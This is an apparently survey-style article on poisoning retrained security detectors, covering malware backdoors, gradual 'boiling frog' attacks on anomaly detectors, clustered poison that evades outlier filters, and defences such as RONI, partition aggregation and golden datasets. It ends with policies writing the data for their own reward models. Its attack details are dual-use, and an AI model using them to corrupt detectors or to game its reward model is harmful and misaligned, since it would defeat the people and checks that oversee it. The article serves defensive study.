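Against the classifier alone, the attack got between 87% and 100% of the malware through with 100 planted Windows files in a training set of about 35,000 items, depending on the substitute model. With 500 planted Android apps, it got more than 99% through.

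Much of this success did not come from the poisoning. The researchers also added the same triggers to malware without planting any files, which makes the attack an exploratory one. For triggers designed on a substitute classifier, the share of malware that got past the classifier was:

| Trigger | No planted files | With planted files |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, small changes | 78% | 86% (1,000 planted) |
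| Windows, large changes | 100% | 100% (1,000 planted) |
| Android, 50 features | 72% | 88% (4,000 planted) |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% (4,000 planted) |

The large triggers already made malware look harmless, so poisoning could add almost nothing. It helped more when the attacker could make only small changes.

Adding more planted files sometimes made the attack less successful, however, when it had to evade both the classifier and the drift detector. This happened with CADE and with a version of Transcendent that used the same kind of embedding. The classifier still judged the malware harmless, but the drift detector more often sent it to an analyst.

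Yang, Lie and Papernot explain this by crowding in the embedding. Besides separating the classes, the embedding has to retain enough information to reconstruct each file's features, so different files need different positions. Room near the centre of the harmless class is limited. As the number of planted files grows, the model places files with the trigger further out, and malware with the trigger moves out with them. The malware then looks unusual and is sent to an analyst.

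The measured distances mostly fit this account. With an embedding of eight numbers and a trigger designed on a similar model, the average distance of triggered malware from the harmless centre doubled when the attacker planted 1,000 Windows files instead of 100. With an embedding of 128 numbers, which has more room, the distance fell slightly. For Android apps, which have many more features to reconstruct, the distance grew even in the larger embedding, but it fell in the small embedding when the attacker designed the trigger on an ordinary classifier. The researchers suggest that triggers designed on an embedding model do worse because they push files towards the centre, where there is the least room. They did not train a drift detector without the reconstruction requirement, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

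The study also assumes that every file added during retraining belongs to the attacker. In practice, most of the unusual files that analysts label would come from other people. Those files would dilute the poison, but they would also take up space in the embedding, so they could ease or worsen the crowding. The largest attacks are also unrealistic because, if analysts can label 500 files a month, 4,000 planted apps would take up all their time for eight months.

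The same assumption leaves the attacker's first task largely untested. The researchers added the most unusual of the attacker's files without making them compete for selection against a month of ordinary new files. An attacker might find it hard to get files chosen under those conditions, since a trigger that blends in with harmless software does little to make a file look unusual to a drift detector. Files made to resemble malware may have a better chance, because they lie closer to the boundary between the classes, where Transcendent's scores tend to be low.

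## Moving a detector gradually over many retrainings

In most of the malware experiments above, the attacker planted all the poison in the data for a single retraining. But operators retrain every week or month, so an attacker can spread the poison over many rounds. The attacker sends items that the current detector only just accepts. Retraining on them moves the detector's boundary slightly, and the attacker then sends items that lie a little further out. Each batch looks normal to the detector that receives it. The method suits attacks on detectors that train on whatever they accept, as with pseudo-labelling and SpamAssassin's automatic training rule.

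### A detector with a centre and a radius

The simplest case is an anomaly detector, which learns what normal data looks like and flags everything else. Researchers first studied this kind of poisoning while designing systems to detect viruses and network intrusions, according to *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019). Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph of the Berkeley group published an analysis in 2006. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) extended their analysis to detectors that discard old data.

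The detector represents each item as a point and calculates the average of its training points, called the centre. It accepts new points within a distance r of the centre and rejects the rest. Accepted points join the training data and the detector recalculates the centre, but r stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov consider a fixed r realistic because operators usually set such thresholds by hand after looking at false alarms. If the detector also learned r from the data, attackers could poison r too.

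The attacker wants the detector to accept a target point outside the boundary. The best point to send lies r from the current centre, in the direction of the target. The detector would reject anything further out, and a point closer in or off to one side would move the centre less towards the target. If the target lies 4r from the original centre, the attacker has to move the centre by 3r.

Suppose first that the attacker knows where the centre is and supplies all the new data. An attacker who can observe the traffic to a server can roughly meet the first assumption, because they see about the same data as the detector and can estimate the centre from it.

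### Why forgetting old data helps the attacker

Suppose the detector keeps everything and starts with n honest points. Adding a point at distance r to a set of N points moves their average by r / (N + 1). After i attack points, the centre has therefore moved by

r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r ln(1 + i/n)

With n = 1,000, the first attack point moves the centre by about 0.001r, but the 10,000th moves it by only about 0.00009r, because it is averaged with nearly 11,000 others. To shift the centre by D radii, the attacker needs about n(e^D − 1) points, or about 19,100 for a shift of 3r. Nelson and Joseph's main result was that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance, which helps the defender.

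However, a detector that never forgets adapts more and more slowly to honest changes in the data. If it keeps only n points and each new point replaces a randomly chosen old one, the removed point lies at the centre on average. Every attack point then moves the centre by r/n on average, however long the attack has lasted, so the total shift is

r × i/n

A shift of 3r now takes 3,000 points instead of 19,100. Kloft and Laskov prove the same rate for a detector that stores only the centre and subtracts one average point at each update.

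Many operators would instead discard the oldest point. Kloft and Laskov say that this rule can be handled similarly, but a direct calculation shows that it is worse for the defender. At first, each attack point replaces an honest one from around the original centre. As the centre moves away, those old points lie further and further behind it, so removing one moves the centre by more than r/n. The centre eventually advances by about 2r for every n attack points, and a shift of 3r takes only about 1,670. The number of attack points needed with n = 1,000 is:

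| Shift of the centre | All data kept | Random point replaced | Oldest point replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1r | 1,720 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 3r | 19,100 | 3,000 | 1,670 |
| 5r | 147,000 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

Whether the detector discards old data matters a lot when the attacker's target is far away, but hardly at all when it lies just outside the boundary. For a shift of 0.18r, the attacker needs only 17 more points if the detector keeps all its data than if it replaces data at random.

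Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule that preserves the variety of the training data by removing the old point most similar to the new one. In simulations with 100 initial points, the centre still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when the points had more dimensions (separate measurements per item). The rule was about as safe as keeping every point when there were few dimensions, but even less safe than subtracting an average point when there were many.

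### The number of retrainings

All these figures are for a detector that updates after every new point. If the operator retrains weekly, every attack point sent during a week has to lie within r of the same centre. One retraining therefore cannot move the centre by more than r, even if the attacker sends millions of points.

If a detector keeps all its data, the attacker's best strategy is to enlarge the training set by the same factor before each retraining, which means sending more poison each time. To move the centre by 3r in ten retrainings, the attacker has to enlarge the set by about 43% each time. That takes 429 points before the first retraining and about 10,600 before the last, for a total of 34,400. The attacker needs fewer points when the detector retrains more often. The same shift would take 255,000 points over four retrainings, but 19,100 if the detector updated after every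 point.

### The limit set by the attacker's share

In practice, honest data keeps arriving too. Suppose that a share v of the new points comes from the attacker and that the honest points remain centred where they were before the attack. When the centre has moved a distance D, each attack point lies r ahead of it, and the honest points lie D behind it on average. The two pulls balance when v × r = (1 − v) × D, so the shift settles at

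D = r × v / (1 − v)

At a share of 5% the shift settles at 0.053r, at 20% it settles at 0.25r, and at 50% it settles at r. An attacker who wants to move the centre by 3r has to supply 75% of the new data. As v approaches 100%, the limit disappears and the attack becomes the one in the table above. The experiments by Yang, Lie and Papernot on malware drift detectors also assumed a share of 100%. (A policy may also write nearly all the new data for its own reward model, which a later section takes up.)

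An attacker who controls less than 100% of the new training data can move the detector only up to a limit, no matter how much effort they spend. Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than one under which the required effort grows exponentially.

The limit is the same whether the detector keeps its old data or replaces it, but the attacker takes longer to approach it if the detector keeps the data. With n = 1,000 and a share of 5%, the centre covers 95% of the distance to the limit after about 3,150 new points if the detector replaces old points at random, and after about 22,400 if it keeps them all. A larger window of stored data also slows the attack without lowering the limit.

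The limit applies to the centre's average position. The actual position varies around that average because the detector receives a random mix of points. For n = 1,000 and v = 5%, the standard deviation is at most about 0.024r by Kloft and Laskov's variance formula, which is almost half the limit. The centre could therefore reach a target slightly beyond the limit by chance, though a larger window makes this less likely.

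### When honest data falls outside the boundary

The formula assumes that the detector always accepts honest data. That is reasonable for a small shift, but after a large one the detector rejects some honest points because they lie more than r from the new centre, and they no longer pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies 20% of the new points and the detector has begun to reject half of the honest ones. The attacker's share of the accepted points is now 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or a third, and the formula gives a limit of 0.5r instead of 0.25r. The true limit is higher still, because the honest points that the detector still accepts are those nearest the attacker's side. The limit of r for a 50% share is also too low, because a centre that had moved that far would lie on the original boundary and the detector would be rejecting some honest points.

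Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false positive rate. If the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe earlier version. Under some further assumptions, including that honest data is symmetric around the original centre along the line to the target, they prove that the average shift stays below

r × [v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

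With v = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058r, barely more than the 0.053r from the simpler formula. But the operator has to know which rejected points were honest. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate.

The formula also assumes that honest data does not change during the attack, either by itself or in response. If normal behaviour drifted towards the target, the attacker would need a smaller share. Honest users might also change what they send once the detector begins to block it. This could weaken the attack if their new behaviour is closer to the original centre, or strengthen it if it is closer to the attacker's target.

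### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on requests they had recorded over ten days from a web server at a German research institute. The targets were 20 real exploits, inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. Their detector represented each request by the three-character sequences it contained.

In the first experiment, the attacker supplied all the new data. The detector held 250 requests and always replaced the one most similar to the new request. It accepted each exploit after the attacker had sent about 5 to 88 requests, or 2% to 35% of the number it held. The centre moved roughly half as fast as r × i/n predicts, because the attacker had to send real sequences of characters that only approximated the ideal points.

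The attack needed so few requests because the exploits lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the boundary. This distance also determines what share of the traffic an attacker needs when honest traffic keeps arriving. Solving the formula for v gives D / (r + D), which is 5.5% for the nearest exploit and 15.2% for the furthest. For 15 of the 20 exploits, the attacker needs at least 13% of the traffic.

In a simulation in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), the attack on the furthest exploit failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, close to the predicted 15.2%. The 2012 paper adds a simulation for the nearest exploit, where the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. The formula was therefore accurate for small shifts, where the detector still accepts nearly all honest data, but neither simulation tested it for a shift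 as large as r.

This protects busier sites more. To supply 15% of a site's requests, an attacker has to add about 176,000 a day if the site already gets a million, but only about 176 if it gets a thousand.

### The boiling frog attack

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested gradual poisoning on a more complex detector, which monitored traffic in a large computer network. The attacker wanted to send a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, across the network undetected.

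The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data varies most. Traffic on different links of a network tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions describe most of the normal variation. In data from Abilene, a US research network, four directions were enough to do this for 54 links. The detector subtracted the variation along these directions and raised an alarm if too much remained.

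An attacker can exploit this by sending extra traffic, which the researchers call chaff, along the route of the planned flood. If the chaff makes traffic on that route vary enough, PCA treats the variation as one of the normal directions. The detector then subtracts most of the flood as normal variation before checking for anomalies.

The researchers compared attackers with different amounts of information. One added chaff at random times. Another knew the current traffic on the link where the chaff entered, and added more when traffic was already above average, which increases the variation most. A third knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which is unrealistic but shows how effective such an attack could be. This attacker's best strategy was still to send all the chaff along the route of the planned flood.

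The first experiments tested attacks that lasted one week. The detector was trained on one week of Abilene data, and the next week's data was used for simulated floods. Small amounts of chaff compromised the detector, and moderate amounts brought its performance close to random guessing.

Adding a lot of chaff in one week may itself set off the alarm. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore designed a slower attack, named after the folk tale of a frog that stays in water as it gradually heats up. The attacker adds a little chaff in the first week. At the end of the week, the operator removes everything the detector flagged and retrains the detector on the rest. The new detector tolerates slightly more variation along the chosen route, so the attacker can add more chaff the following week. This continues until the week of the flood, when the attacker stops adding chaff.

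The slow attack let as many floods through as the one-week attacks did, with far less chaff but over a longer time. The operator's weekly clean-up did not prevent this, because it relied on the previous week's detector, which the attacker had already poisoned.

The PCA detector retrained from scratch each week, so it kept none of the earlier chaff directly. If the attacker's share stayed at 5%, a centroid detector trained only on the latest week's data would soon reach its limit. It would shift by 0.05r after one week and by 0.0526r after three. The boiling frog attacker gets further by increasing the amount of chaff every week. The PCA detector also learns its alarm threshold from the training data, so it lacks the protection of a fixed radius.

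The multi-week test used artificial traffic whose general pattern stayed the same from week to week. The researchers had six months of real Abilene data, but it changed so much that the PCA detector was unreliable from one week to the next, even without an attack. They argue that stable traffic should be easy for the detector, which makes its failure more telling. But although changes in real traffic could hide the chaff, they could also undo its effect or cause the detector to flag it by accident, so stable traffic may be easy for the attacker too.

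### The ANTIDOTE defence

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, keeps the basic design of the PCA detector but replaces the statistics that a few extreme values can distort. Ordinary PCA finds directions with a large standard deviation, which depends on the squared distance of each value from the mean. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their median.

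Suppose the traffic on a route varies evenly between 50 and 150 units, and an attacker raises a randomly chosen tenth of the measurements to 500. The standard deviation rises from about 29 to 123, so PCA would give this route much more weight. The median absolute deviation rises only from 25 to about 28. It would still be about 28 if the attacker raised them to 5,000 instead, because the median depends on how many values are extreme, not how extreme they are.

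ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold from medians. The usual threshold assumes that the leftover traffic follows a bell curve, but large values were more common in the Abilene data than a bell curve predicts. ANTIDOTE uses a distribution that allows for them, to avoid raising too many false alarms.

In one example, the attacker with complete information poisoned 35% of the data. The main direction found by ordinary PCA swung sharply towards the attacked route, while ANTIDOTE's moved noticeably less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE missed far fewer floods than PCA under poisoning and protected nearly all routes through the network. Without poisoning, its error rates were not significantly different from PCA's. ANTIDOTE also rejected more of the contaminated training data, which is particularly useful against a boiling frog attack because that attack relies on each week's chaff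 getting into the next week's training data.

The chaff in these tests was designed to increase variance, which ordinary PCA uses. An attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE could try to move many measurements slightly instead of a few by a lot. The chaff would have to be more persistent, since a median resists arbitrarily large changes only while fewer than half of the values are corrupted.

### Noticing a slow shift

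An operator can also monitor for gradual shifts. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide for intrusion detection, recommends freezing updates when the data drifts abnormally and having an analyst approve large changes. Its example of an alert is a change of more than 20% in important features.

Such an alert works poorly if it compares each model only with the one before. An attacker who raises a feature by 19% per retraining never triggers it but doubles the feature in four rounds. Comparing every model with the same older version would reveal the increase, but ordinary drift also accumulates and would eventually trigger the alert. The operator would still have to find out whether an attack or drift caused the change, for example by testing the new model on trusted data before release.

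## Screening new data and testing the retrained detector

An operator can screen new data for poisoned items before training, limit their influence during training, or test the retrained detector for damage. All three defences require the operator to know something in advance, and attackers can exploit gaps in that knowledge.

### Testing each email before training on it

The researchers who devised the dictionary attack also proposed a defence, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It measures how many extra mistakes a small filter makes after training on the new email. Nelson and colleagues tested it as follows:

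1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from the mail already collected, half of them spam.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and a second on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Classify the 50 validation emails with both filters and count how many more the second one gets wrong.
4. Repeat this for five independent draws and average the results.
5. Reject the new email if the average damage is above a threshold.

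The researchers tested this on 120 ordinary spam emails and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack email reduced the number of ham emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25. Ordinary spam emails reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two values catches every attack email with no false alarms, but they found this gap in the same small experiment they used to judge the defence.

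A single email has a visible effect here because the training set is tiny. With Robinson's constants, a word that appears in one of ten ham emails and no spam scores 0.25, which is evidence of ham. One dictionary email raises the score to 0.48, and SpamBayes ignores words that score so close to 0.5. In a training set of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam emails, the same attack email would have a smaller effect on a word that appears in 10 ham emails and no spam, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.12.

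RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. It checks whether a training email makes the filter misclassify past mail, but a focused attack targets an email that has not arrived yet. Suppose the attack emails contain the names of a rival company, its product and its sales manager. If none of the validation emails mention these names, the attack changes the scores of words that the test never uses. A larger validation set helps only if it contains mail that resembles the target. An operator who knew which email the attacker wanted to block could protect it more simply, such as by always accepting mail from that sender.

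RONI also failed on malware. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) attacked Drebin, an Android malware detector. To hide one malicious app, they planted harmless apps in the training data, each with about ten of the malicious app's features copied into it. An attacker who knew the detector and its training data succeeded for half of the targets, using an average of 77 planted apps, or about 0.1% of the training set. RONI often ran out of time, and it undid none of the 97 successful attacks on which it finished.

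The researchers then gave RONI the app that the detector had misclassified, and RONI measured how each training item affected the classification of that app alone. This version repaired only 15% of the attacks, because each planted app did little harm by itself. Neither version had a trusted validation set, so the comparison with the original experiment is somewhat unfair.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that an operator with enough trusted data could train on it alone, and that it is an open question whether a small amount is enough. RONI takes a lot of computation, because the number of models to train grows with the number of items. Suciu and colleagues could not run it on an image classifier because it would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks for each threshold.

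### Removing outliers

It is cheaper to examine all the training data together and discard the most unusual items. This needs no trusted data, but it assumes that poisoned items look different from honest ones. Koh and colleagues tested five such filters on a linear classifier trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron collection. Each filter discarded the 5% of each class that ranked worst on one measure:

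- distance from the average of the class;
- distance from that average along the line joining the averages of the two classes;
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the item's label;
- distance from the main directions in which the data varies;
- distance from the item's fifth-nearest neighbour.

An attacker who added 3% poisoned emails, about 124 in all, raised the classifier's error rate from 3% to about 24%, even with the most effective filter in place. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade such defences, had failed against them.

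The new attacks placed their emails in tight clusters. An email with five near-copies always has close neighbours, so it passes the last filter. A cluster also pulls the model and the main directions of variation towards itself, which helps its emails pass two of the other filters. (Near-identical copies protected Bi-Iocane's planted files in a similar way.) The class averages are harder to move with so few emails, so for the two filters that use these averages, the researchers searched for the most damaging emails within the permitted distance.

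This attacker had the unusual advantage of knowing the training data, the test data and the training method, and of controlling the labels. The emails were only lists of word counts, which might look like nonsense to a human reader. When the operator used a different training method from the one the attacker expected, the filter based on fit prevented much of the damage. The effect of the attacks also depended heavily on the data. They raised the error rate from 1% to 8% on one collection of images but had almost no effect on another.

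An error rate of 24% is easy to notice. NIST's March 2025 guidance says that standard performance measures usually reveal availability attacks, though preventing them during training would be better. Outlier removal also discards unusual honest items, including the first examples of new kinds of malware. Drift detectors flag these same files for analysts because the malware detector needs to learn from them.

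Another method, called micromodels, trains a separate model on the data that arrived in each period and has the models vote on which items look suspicious. A short attack affects only a few of the models, but a boiling frog attack can affect most of them. In tests by Suciu and colleagues, micromodels repaired 55% of the attacks on a system that predicts data breaches, but reduced its overall performance to 91% of the original level. On the Android detector, the method rejected all the training data.

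### Adjusting the thresholds

Even if the poison stays in the training set, the operator can adjust the score thresholds the filter uses to classify mail. A dictionary attack raises the scores of almost all mail, so ham may still score lower than spam even when much of the ham is above the usual threshold. Nelson and colleagues therefore tried dynamic thresholds. They trained the filter on half of the training set, scored the other half and chose new thresholds from those scores.

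For any threshold, let S be the number of spam emails that score below it and H the number of ham emails that score above it. The researchers set the upper threshold, above which mail counts as spam, where

S / (S + H) = 0.95

The upper threshold has 19 spam emails below it for every ham email above it, so spam makes up 0.95 of those emails. At the lower threshold, below which mail counts as ham, that share is 0.05. A second version used shares of 0.90 and 0.10.

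With this defense, the filter marked no ham as spam at any attack size, and only a moderate amount as "unsure". However, it marked almost all the spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training set, so users would have had to sort it by hand. This probably happened because the attack raised the scores of some ham into the range of the spam. The upper threshold then had to rise until very little ham scored above it, and by that point most of the spam scored below it.

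The method needs correctly labelled mail that is similar to what will arrive next. It would probably not stop a focused attack, because such an attack raises the score of one future email and barely changes the scores used to set the thresholds.

### Training that limits the attacker's influence

Robust training changes the learning algorithm so that a small number of bad items cannot have a large effect. ANTIDOTE did this for network traffic by using medians. Classifiers are vulnerable partly because training usually minimises a loss that grows with how badly the model misjudges each item. A few extreme items can therefore have much more influence than they would if training minimised the number of mistakes.

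Koh and colleagues calculate that if training directly minimised the number of mistakes a detector makes on its training data, an attacker who controlled a share ε of that data could add at most ε / (1 − ε) to its error rate on the honest part. For a share of 3%, that is about 3 percentage points, compared with the 21 points that their attack added on the Enron emails. But finding the detector with the fewest mistakes can be computationally infeasible.

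*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) guarantees a limit on the effect of each planted item, for any learning algorithm whose result depends only on its training data. The operator divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate detector on each and takes a majority vote. A fixed function of each item's content determines its part, so adding an item never moves the others. Each planted item therefore affects only one detector and can change only one vote.

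Suppose that k is odd and that, without an attack, the winning verdict leads by d votes. Changing one vote reduces the lead by two. An attacker therefore cannot change the verdict without adding or removing at least

(d + 1) / 2

training items. This holds whatever the items contain and however they are labelled, so it covers targeted attacks as well as indiscriminate ones.

The price is that each detector learns from much less data. Bi-Iocane's developers used about 169,000 training files. For a set of that size, the guarantee is:

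| Parts | Files per part | Planted files that cannot change a unanimous verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33,800 | 2 |
| 51 | 3,300 | 25 |
| 201 | 840 | 100 |
| 1,001 | 170 | 500 |
| 12,001 | 14 | 6,000 |

With five parts, the number used against Bi-Iocane, the defense guarantees nothing against more than two planted files. Protection against 100 copies of one target takes at least 201 parts, and with 201, all the detectors have to agree. Protection against the full attack, with 100 copies of each of 60 targets, would take so many parts that each detector would have only 14 files, far too few to learn from.

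The method has worked better on images, where *Deep Partition Aggregation* certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions of training items. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each item to train more than one detector.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger would not work without poisoned data. Many of the triggers that Yang, Lie and Papernot tested on malware worked without it. Planted items also accumulate if the operator keeps all old data, so an attacker who adds 50 files a week exceeds a limit of 399 in eight weeks.

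### Comparing the new detector with the old one

Bursztein recommends three ways to compare a retrained detector's verdicts with those of the one in service. In a dark launch, both detectors process the same live traffic, but only the old one's verdicts take effect. An A/B test puts the new detector in charge of a small fraction of the traffic. Backtesting runs the new detector on past traffic, which may by now have more reliable labels.

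A dark launch needs no labels and puts no users at risk. It also covers items that nobody thought to include in a test set. But retraining is supposed to change some verdicts, so the operator has to find the suspicious changes among the useful ones.

Suppose a mail service receives 10 million messages a day, and the old and new filters disagree on 20,000 of them. One company sent 300 messages that day, and the new filter marks as spam 270 that the old one marked as ham. Those 270 are only 1.35% of the disagreements, so a random sample of 50 would probably include none or one. If the operator groups the disagreements by sender, the company stands out because the new filter blocks 90% of its mail.

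The comparison can only reveal changes that affect the traffic in the trial. If the rival's bid does not arrive during the trial, the comparison cannot show whether the two filters would classify it differently. Similarly, a backdoor has no visible effect until someone submits malware with the trigger, and an attacker can wait to do that until the new detector is in service.

An A/B test also shows how real users react to the new filter, and they may report spam that it let through. However, attackers can manipulate those reports through the vote gaming described earlier, and the new filter's mistakes affect some users. In all three kinds of comparison, the old detector may already have been poisoned in earlier rounds.

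### Golden datasets

Bursztein also recommends a golden dataset, a curated set of attacks and normal content that the new detector must classify correctly before release. This protects well against large failures, such as a filter that suddenly blocks a third of all ham. How well it protects against smaller attacks depends on which items the set contains and how the operator scores the result.

Testing average accuracy is unlikely to reveal a targeted attack. In Suciu and colleagues' experiments on Android malware, the poisoned detectors kept 99% of their original performance on average, although each missed the attacker's chosen app. If an attack causes a filter to block one in 10,000 legitimate emails, a random test set of 10,000 legitimate emails has a 37% chance of containing none of the blocked ones. If it contains one or two, those errors are hard to distinguish from the filter's ordinary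 mistakes.

The operator can instead list items that the retrained detector must classify correctly. A list that included the genuine TikTok app would have exposed most of the successful attacks in the AndroVenom simulation. Such a list works well for popular programs and important senders, because the operator can guess that someone might want to block them. It works less well for malware, because the operator can include known samples from every family but not a file that the attacker has yet to release.

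The operator cannot include an unknown backdoor trigger in the tests either, but some methods look for one in the data or the finished model. NIST notes that most of these methods were designed for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns, and that Severi and colleagues found some of the data-cleaning methods ineffective against their malware backdoors.

A golden dataset also goes out of date. The ageing detectors in the *LAMDA* experiments would have kept passing tests on a golden dataset from 2014, even as they came to miss most new malware. An outdated dataset could also block a good update, if the new detector is much better at recognising current malware but slightly worse on samples that no longer circulate.

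Even the labels can become wrong. Suciu and colleagues submitted 19,632 altered Android apps to VirusTotal, all made from apps labeled harmless in the Drebin collection. For 7,785 of them, the original app's label was no longer correct, probably because antivirus products had begun to detect that app after the collection was created. A test that used the old label would count a detector's correct flagging of such an app as an error.

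The operator therefore has to keep adding new items to the test set, which gives attackers a chance to insert their own. Koh and colleagues warn that people can miss clean-label items, which then enter trusted data. Collecting test items separately and delaying their labelling reduces this risk, but the test set then lags behind the newest threats. Reporting results by the month in which items first appeared at least keeps good results on old items from hiding poor results on recent ones.

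### Tracing and undoing an attack

Some attacks will pass every test, so the operator needs a way to recover. Bursztein advises preparing and rehearsing an incident response plan, including controls to delay or halt processing while engineers investigate the classifier. If the operator has kept the previous version, restoring it, called a rollback, is the quickest remedy, but that version lacks whatever the new one had learned about recent spam or malware. After a slow attack, the operator may have to go back several versions to find a clean one.

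Rolling back the detector leaves any planted items in its training data, and the next retraining brings the attack back unless the operator removes them. This requires provenance records, which show where each item came from, when it arrived and how it got its label. If one planted file turns up, the operator can use the records to find everything else the same account submitted. An attacker can make this harder by spreading the items over many accounts, or by submitting them through a public service that does not pass on the uploader's identity.

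NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. It recommends access controls, data cleaning and validation, and checks on a dataset's origin and integrity. Access controls and integrity checks stop someone from secretly altering stored data, but they do little against a spammer who sends an email in the usual way, because its recorded origin is accurate and nobody has tampered with it.

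NIST also describes poison forensics, which starts from a deployed detector's wrong verdict and traces it back to the training items that caused it. Unlike RONI, it doesn't require predicting which future item the attacker is targeting, because the attack has already revealed it. Testing items one at a time is not enough to trace the error when many items cause the damage together, as the weak results of RONI with hindsight show. Someone also has to notice the wrong verdict first, and the victim of a focused attack may never do so.

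## When a policy writes the data for its own reward model

A reward model, like a spam filter, goes out of date when the items it scores change. In reinforcement learning, training the policy causes this change by moving its outputs away from those the reward model learned from. When developers retrain the reward model, the policy writes most or all of the newly rated outputs.

### One refresh cycle

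Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the standard cycle (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

1. The current policy writes two outputs for each of a set of prompts.
2. Raters choose the better output in each pair.
3. The developers train a new reward model on these choices, with or without those from earlier rounds.
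4. They train the policy to raise the new model's scores, and the updated policy writes the outputs for the next round.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts scores into predicted choices. If outputs A and B have the scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under this formula.

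In step 4, developers normally subtract a penalty from the score, so that training raises

R(output) − β × ln[π(output) / π₀(output)]

π(output) is the probability that the current policy produces the output, π₀(output) is the same probability for the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model learned from, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

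The reward model can be updated rarely or often. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested one version that updated it after every 25,600 choices and another that updated it after every 64.

### Why a frozen reward model becomes unreliable

Training a policy against a fixed reward model almost always raises the policy's scores from that model. But according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the outputs improve by human standards only at first and then often get worse, a problem called overoptimisation.

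Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that more ratings of the original outputs would not solve the problem. A reward model cannot reproduce human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the outputs in its data. A different approximation would be best for the outputs the policy produces later. In a toy example, they trained a very small neural network to predict a reward that varied over a two-dimensional area. The network was accurate where the policy started. As the policy moved, the network's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then declined.

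*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decay in a language model. The policy wrote critiques of pairs of answers, and a second model scored the critiques. Frozen and refreshed versions of the scoring model started out about equally accurate on held-out examples, but the frozen version gradually became less accurate during training while the refreshed version stayed accurate.

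The policy's own outputs may also be unusually good training data for the reward model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a policy to raise its reward tends to produce outputs that the reward model scores wrongly, which are the ones it most needs to be trained on. The proof covers small policy updates and assumes that policy training exposes the reward model's errors. In this way the policy helps find useful training examples, as active learning does for malware teams.

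### How the loop differs from a detector's

The two loops have similar parts, but different parties control them:

| | Spam or malware detector | Refreshed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies new items | Anyone, including attackers | The current policy |
| Who labels them | Analysts, users, other detectors or the detector itself | Usually human raters or a separate model |
| Who selects them | The operator | The developers, who choose the prompts and the outputs to rate |
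| Share from the attacker or policy | Usually small | Up to 100% |
| What shapes the items | The attacker's goals, which may include changing the next detector | Training that raises the current reward model's scores |

A policy that supplies every output determines which mistakes the raters see, but it does not control what the reward model learns, because the raters label the outputs. When a rater notices that an output is bad, the reward model learns that it is bad. The centroid detector in the fourth row had no labels and learned from whatever it accepted. For that detector, the limit on how far an attacker can shift it disappears as the attacker's share of the data approaches 100%.

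Some methods give up this protection to save the cost of rating. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, the reward model labels the policy's outputs itself. It estimates the average score for a prompt, treats outputs well above the average as good and those well below it as bad, and trains on these labels. Like pseudo-labelling in malware detection, this could reinforce an existing error. In the paper's tests, however, it raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%.

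The other major difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that a spammer may send a message purely for its effect on the next filter. Ordinary training only raises a policy's score from the current reward model, so the policy gains nothing by damaging the next one. Training that spans several reward model refreshes could in principle change this.

### Harm without an attacker

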